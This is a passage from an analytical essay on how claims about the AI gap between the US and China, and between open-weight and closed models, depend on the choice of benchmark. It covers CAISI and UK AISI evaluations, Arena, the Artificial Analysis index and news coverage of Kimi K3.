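In May, CAISI gave a fifth of the weight in its evaluation to ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. It dropped them in July, and none of the 15 benchmarks behind the July rating tests abstract reasoning. Without ARC-AGI-2, and with the other four domains weighted equally, V4 Pro's average deficit in May would have been 5.3 points instead of 7.7 against Claude Opus 4.6, and about 17 points instead of 20 against GPT-5.5. If GLM-5.2 is also weak at these puzzles, the July benchmarks make it look closer to the frontier than the May benchmarks would have.

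ExploitBench, added in July, had the opposite effect, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. The averages can't show how many months each change to the list added to or removed from the lag. Rating V4 Pro on the July list would be a better check. If its lag also shrinks to about six months, the new list explains the improvement. Without that comparison, the fall from eight months to six is weak evidence that China was catching up.

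Z.ai made a bolder claim about coding, placing GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, they scored 75% and 87%. Neither result fits Z.ai's claim, though the claim was about standard coding benchmarks and models using similar numbers of tokens.

### Britain's four to seven months

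In July, UK AISI published its own estimate, which covered only hacking. On short security tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. From these results and V4 Pro's, the institute concluded that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

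The institute warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from this result. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) limits the finding to hacking in its first sentence but not in its headline. Someone who read only the headline would have seen a much broader claim than the institute had made.

Even in hacking, GLM-5.2 matched only older models, from November and February. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. The lag in months could therefore shrink while the gap in ability to the newest models grew. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's tests and Mythos Preview scored 57%. UK AISI said its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

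### The week of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. The Axios article *China just erased America's AI lead* relied on two Arena results, K3's first place in web design and its position above Opus 4.8 in text. These results support the article's narrower statement that K3 had caught up with models that defined the American frontier a few weeks earlier. They don't show that America's lead was gone, because K3 started in a tie for ninth on the text board and Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model.

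Axios also compared K3's arrival with CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek was eight months behind, and suggested that the American lead had collapsed. But the eight-month estimate came from CAISI's tests, while the evidence of a collapse came from Arena, where the gap had been small for well over a year. DeepSeek R1 was only five points behind the leading American model on Arena in February 2025. Switching from CAISI's tests to Arena's votes would have made most of the gap disappear even before Moonshot released K3.

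Faster, Please!'s *Down with American data centers! Up with Chinese AI!* called the Axios headline "sort of, kind of true" and rated K3 about equal to Opus 4.8, perhaps a little higher. That estimate fits the Artificial Analysis index, on which K3 scored one point higher than Opus 4.8.

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes him as saying a gap of six to eight months had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, a South China Morning Post story, leads with the same estimate.

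The claim of "weeks" holds on the Artificial Analysis index, where K3 was about a month and a half behind, but on the Epoch Capabilities Index it was about five months behind. The claimed fall is harder to defend than the July figure, because the earlier figure of six to eight months didn't come from the Artificial Analysis index. On that index, V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind in April and GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June. K3's lag was shorter than both, but by one or two months rather than half a year.

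Other commentators gave longer estimates. Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, suggested a lag of three to five months, down from a disputed six to nine. The blogger thezvi put K3 at least four months behind, with a best guess of six. He also pointed out that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index lay exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, which would mean K3 was a good model that arrived on schedule.

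#### One policy, two readings

The day after Kimi K3 launched, David Sacks, who advises the White House on technology, called its first place in web design "concerning". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports that he blamed bans on new data centres and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. About a week later, he wrote that the panic over Kimi had to stop because American models were still ahead, and further ahead counting unreleased models. InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026) reports that he credited light regulation for the American lead.

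So Sacks drew the same conclusion about regulation from a test that China won and one that it lost. Neither result is evidence for light regulation, though it may still be the right policy. A leaderboard can't show whether safety rules slowed an American developer, and most of the rules Sacks objected to were still proposals.

In the later post, Sacks backed Lutnick, who had cited the joint British and American assessment of K3's hacking skills. That assessment is good evidence that American models lead in writing exploits and attacking networks. It can't establish an overall lead, because UK AISI and CAISI tested nothing else and described the results as preliminary. Lutnick could have made a stronger case for an overall lead by citing the Artificial Analysis index, where Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were ahead of K3, or Epoch AI's index, where they led by more.

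Some sceptics also claimed too much. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI*, an opinion piece published a week after the launch, gives the early technical verdict on K3 as "meh" because it is poor at finding security flaws and uses huge numbers of tokens. K3 does use many tokens, but they are cheap. Artificial Analysis put the average cost per task at $0.95 for K3, $1.06 for Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5, according to Flanders-China. K3's weakness in hacking is also little guide to its ability at office work, in which it had just come first.

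UK AISI had planned to test K3 in the same way as GLM-5.2 once Moonshot published the weights, but the joint assessment, last updated on 12 August, doesn't include results from that test. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, as reported in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The accusation concerns how the developers built their models and includes no measurement of how good the models are.

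### From a record low to falling behind

Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put China's AI gap with the US at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By 5 October the figure was 3%. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the scores behind the 3% figure, which come from LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Four days later, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) repeated the 3% figure as the lowest on record.

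LiveBench scores have a real zero, so this percentage means more than Stanford's, but it describes only one test. On version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, released at the end of the same month, V4.1 Flash scored 32 and the leader scored 58, a deficit of 45%. The leaders may have been different models and the settings may have differed, but neither is likely to account for the difference between 3% and 45%. The newer, harder tests in version 5.0 separate these models much more than LiveBench does. LiveBench's own ranking also looks less even than the 3% suggests, since only three of its top 15 models were Chinese.

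By November, the coverage had reversed. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. The article acknowledges that a change in the index's method contributed to the gap. It also suggests that tighter export controls and better defences against distillation (training a model on another model's answers) could leave Chinese models nine months behind. This is a forecast, and no test has measured such a lag for K3.1 Pro.

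A rank can go out of date quickly. The Korea Times reported that K3 fell from third place on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, mainly because American companies had released new models.

### Three comparisons that people merge

Many of these claims treat Chinese models and open-weight models as the same group. Lambert's estimate of three to five months was explicitly for "either" the gap between open and closed models or the gap between China and the United States. For K3 the two gaps are nearly the same, but in general they aren't. Stanford HAI's figures for March 2026 put the comparisons on one scale. The win rates in the table follow from the Elo formula.

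| Comparison | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China | Claude Opus 4.6, 1,503 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, 1,464 | 39 | 56% |
| Closed and open-weight | Claude Opus 4.6, 1,503 | GLM-5, 1,454 | 49 | 57% |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 1,503 | 1,481 | 22 | 53% |
| Anthropic and DeepSeek | 1,503 | 1,424 | 79 | 61% |
| Anthropic and Mistral | 1,503 | 1,416 | 87 | 62% |
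| Anthropic and Meta | 1,503 | 1,335 | 168 | 72% |

The best Chinese model scored higher than the best open-weight model, so it wasn't open-weight itself. Using the open-weight gap to measure China's position would have made China look further behind than it was. The same mistake is possible now, because Alibaba offers its Qwen 4 model only as a service.

The gap between Anthropic and Meta was more than four times the gap between the two countries. Meta's best model also ranked below those of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral. A national comparison uses only the best model from each country, so one good release can change it overnight, and it is weak evidence about the typical developer in either country. Axios wrote that China had erased America's lead, but the evidence concerned one model from one Chinese company. Evidence from two companies would better support a claim about a country, and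 *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* quotes a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who took K3 as a sign that the success of Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, "was not a one-off".

#### Europe

Europe's case depends on the French company Mistral. On Arena in March, Mistral was eight points behind DeepSeek. By Stanford's method, it trailed the leader by about 6%, the same gap that Bloomberg Intelligence later called a record low for China. Someone could have cited that gap to claim that Europe had nearly caught up.

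The Artificial Analysis index score of Mistral Large 4, the company's newest large model, doesn't support that. The model scored 26 points in early November, less than half of Claude Opus 5.5's 58 and 21 below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47. The index is better evidence than the Arena percentage for a claim about difficult work. Arena's votes are more relevant to a government that wants a European chatbot people enjoy using, but they would have to be votes on Large 4 itself.

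#### American open-weight models

American open-weight models have mostly trailed Chinese ones, as gpt-oss did in CAISI's tests. Amazon's Ergo, from December 2026, is a recent example. EconoTimes put Ergo's lag on the Progress Index at 177 days, compared with 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model on that measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro had come out more than five weeks before Ergo.

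The United States and China are closer in models small enough for people to run on their own machines. Tom's Hardware lists Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B at 20 points each on the Artificial Analysis index. Qwen came out several months earlier, so the American model was later to reach the same score.

### What if a government makes a rank its goal?

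A government that wants its country at the frontier could promise a model that ranks in the top five on a well-known index or scores within 10% of the leader. Whoever runs the index would then largely determine whether the government kept its promise.

A top-five goal would have counted Moonshot's K3 as a success in July and a failure in September, although the model hadn't become worse. A 10% goal depends even more on the choice of test. On Arena in March, any model above 1,353 points would have met it, including one that voters rejected in 70% of its comparisons with the leader. Mistral would have qualified easily. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would have met the goal on LiveBench in early October and missed it by a wide margin on the Artificial Analysis index a few weeks later.

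Developers would also have a reason to train for the index the government named, especially if funding depended on it. A more useful goal would specify work the country needs, such as answering legal questions in its own language, and a standard for that work. An independent tester could keep the tasks private and use the same ones at the start and end of the programme. The results would show whether the money had produced a model that people could use, though not whether the country was at the frontier.

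### Matching the measure to the decision

Export controls on advanced chips aim to slow Chinese progress over years. To judge whether they work, a government needs to measure the gap between each country's best models, open or closed, on a scale that stays comparable over time. Epoch AI's index comes closest to providing this. The Business Times reports Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% gap as a reason to doubt the controls, while a month later Tom's Hardware treated an 18-point gap as a possible sign that they were working. Neither figure can settle whether the controls work, because Chinese developers might have done much better with more chips even if the gap is small, and a large gap could have other causes.

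The choice of measure matters most for proposals to slow AI development. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, arguing that the American lead limits how much democracies can slow down. The relevant lead is the forward-looking one, the time Chinese developers would need to reach the level at which American companies paused. Fedasiuk's figure of "weeks" would leave almost no room for a pause. In July, scaling01 forecast that Chinese developers would match Claude Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index nearly eight months after K3's launch. If Chinese developers learn partly from American models' answers, a pause might slow them down too, which would leave more room.

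Better measurement may not be enough to settle this debate. People in Washington told Qian that a bigger lead would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but none could say how big it had to be. Qian argues that much of the fear of China comes from often mistaken beliefs about its talent, electricity and data. For example, of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. A five-month gap on an index will not reassure an official who believes for such reasons that China is about to surge ahead.

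Thorbecke's *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for ‘Open’ AI* reports that, after K3's launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations, which restrict exports to named foreign companies, were "on the table". Bessent accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property through distillation. Capability scores can't prove or disprove that, and records of who sent which requests to American models would be much better evidence. Even an OpenAI executive, Dean Ball, said that distillation couldn't explain K3's performance, according to Flanders-China.

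UK AISI's comparison of open and closed models is the right one for people who defend computer networks, because it estimates how long they have before anyone can download today's best hacking abilities without safeguards. The developer's nationality matters little to them. The lag should be measured against closed models with their safeguards switched off, since defenders need to prepare for what the models are able to do.

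A company buying a model needs test results on work like its own, the cost of a finished task and evidence about security. A model's country of origin is a poor guide to its security. In 2025, CAISI's attacks hijacked DeepSeek's models far more often than American ones, but none of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. CAISI's own adaptive attacks were more effective, and GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models but not for as long as closed American ones. A buyer whose model will read email from strangers would learn more from these results than from claims about which country is ahead.
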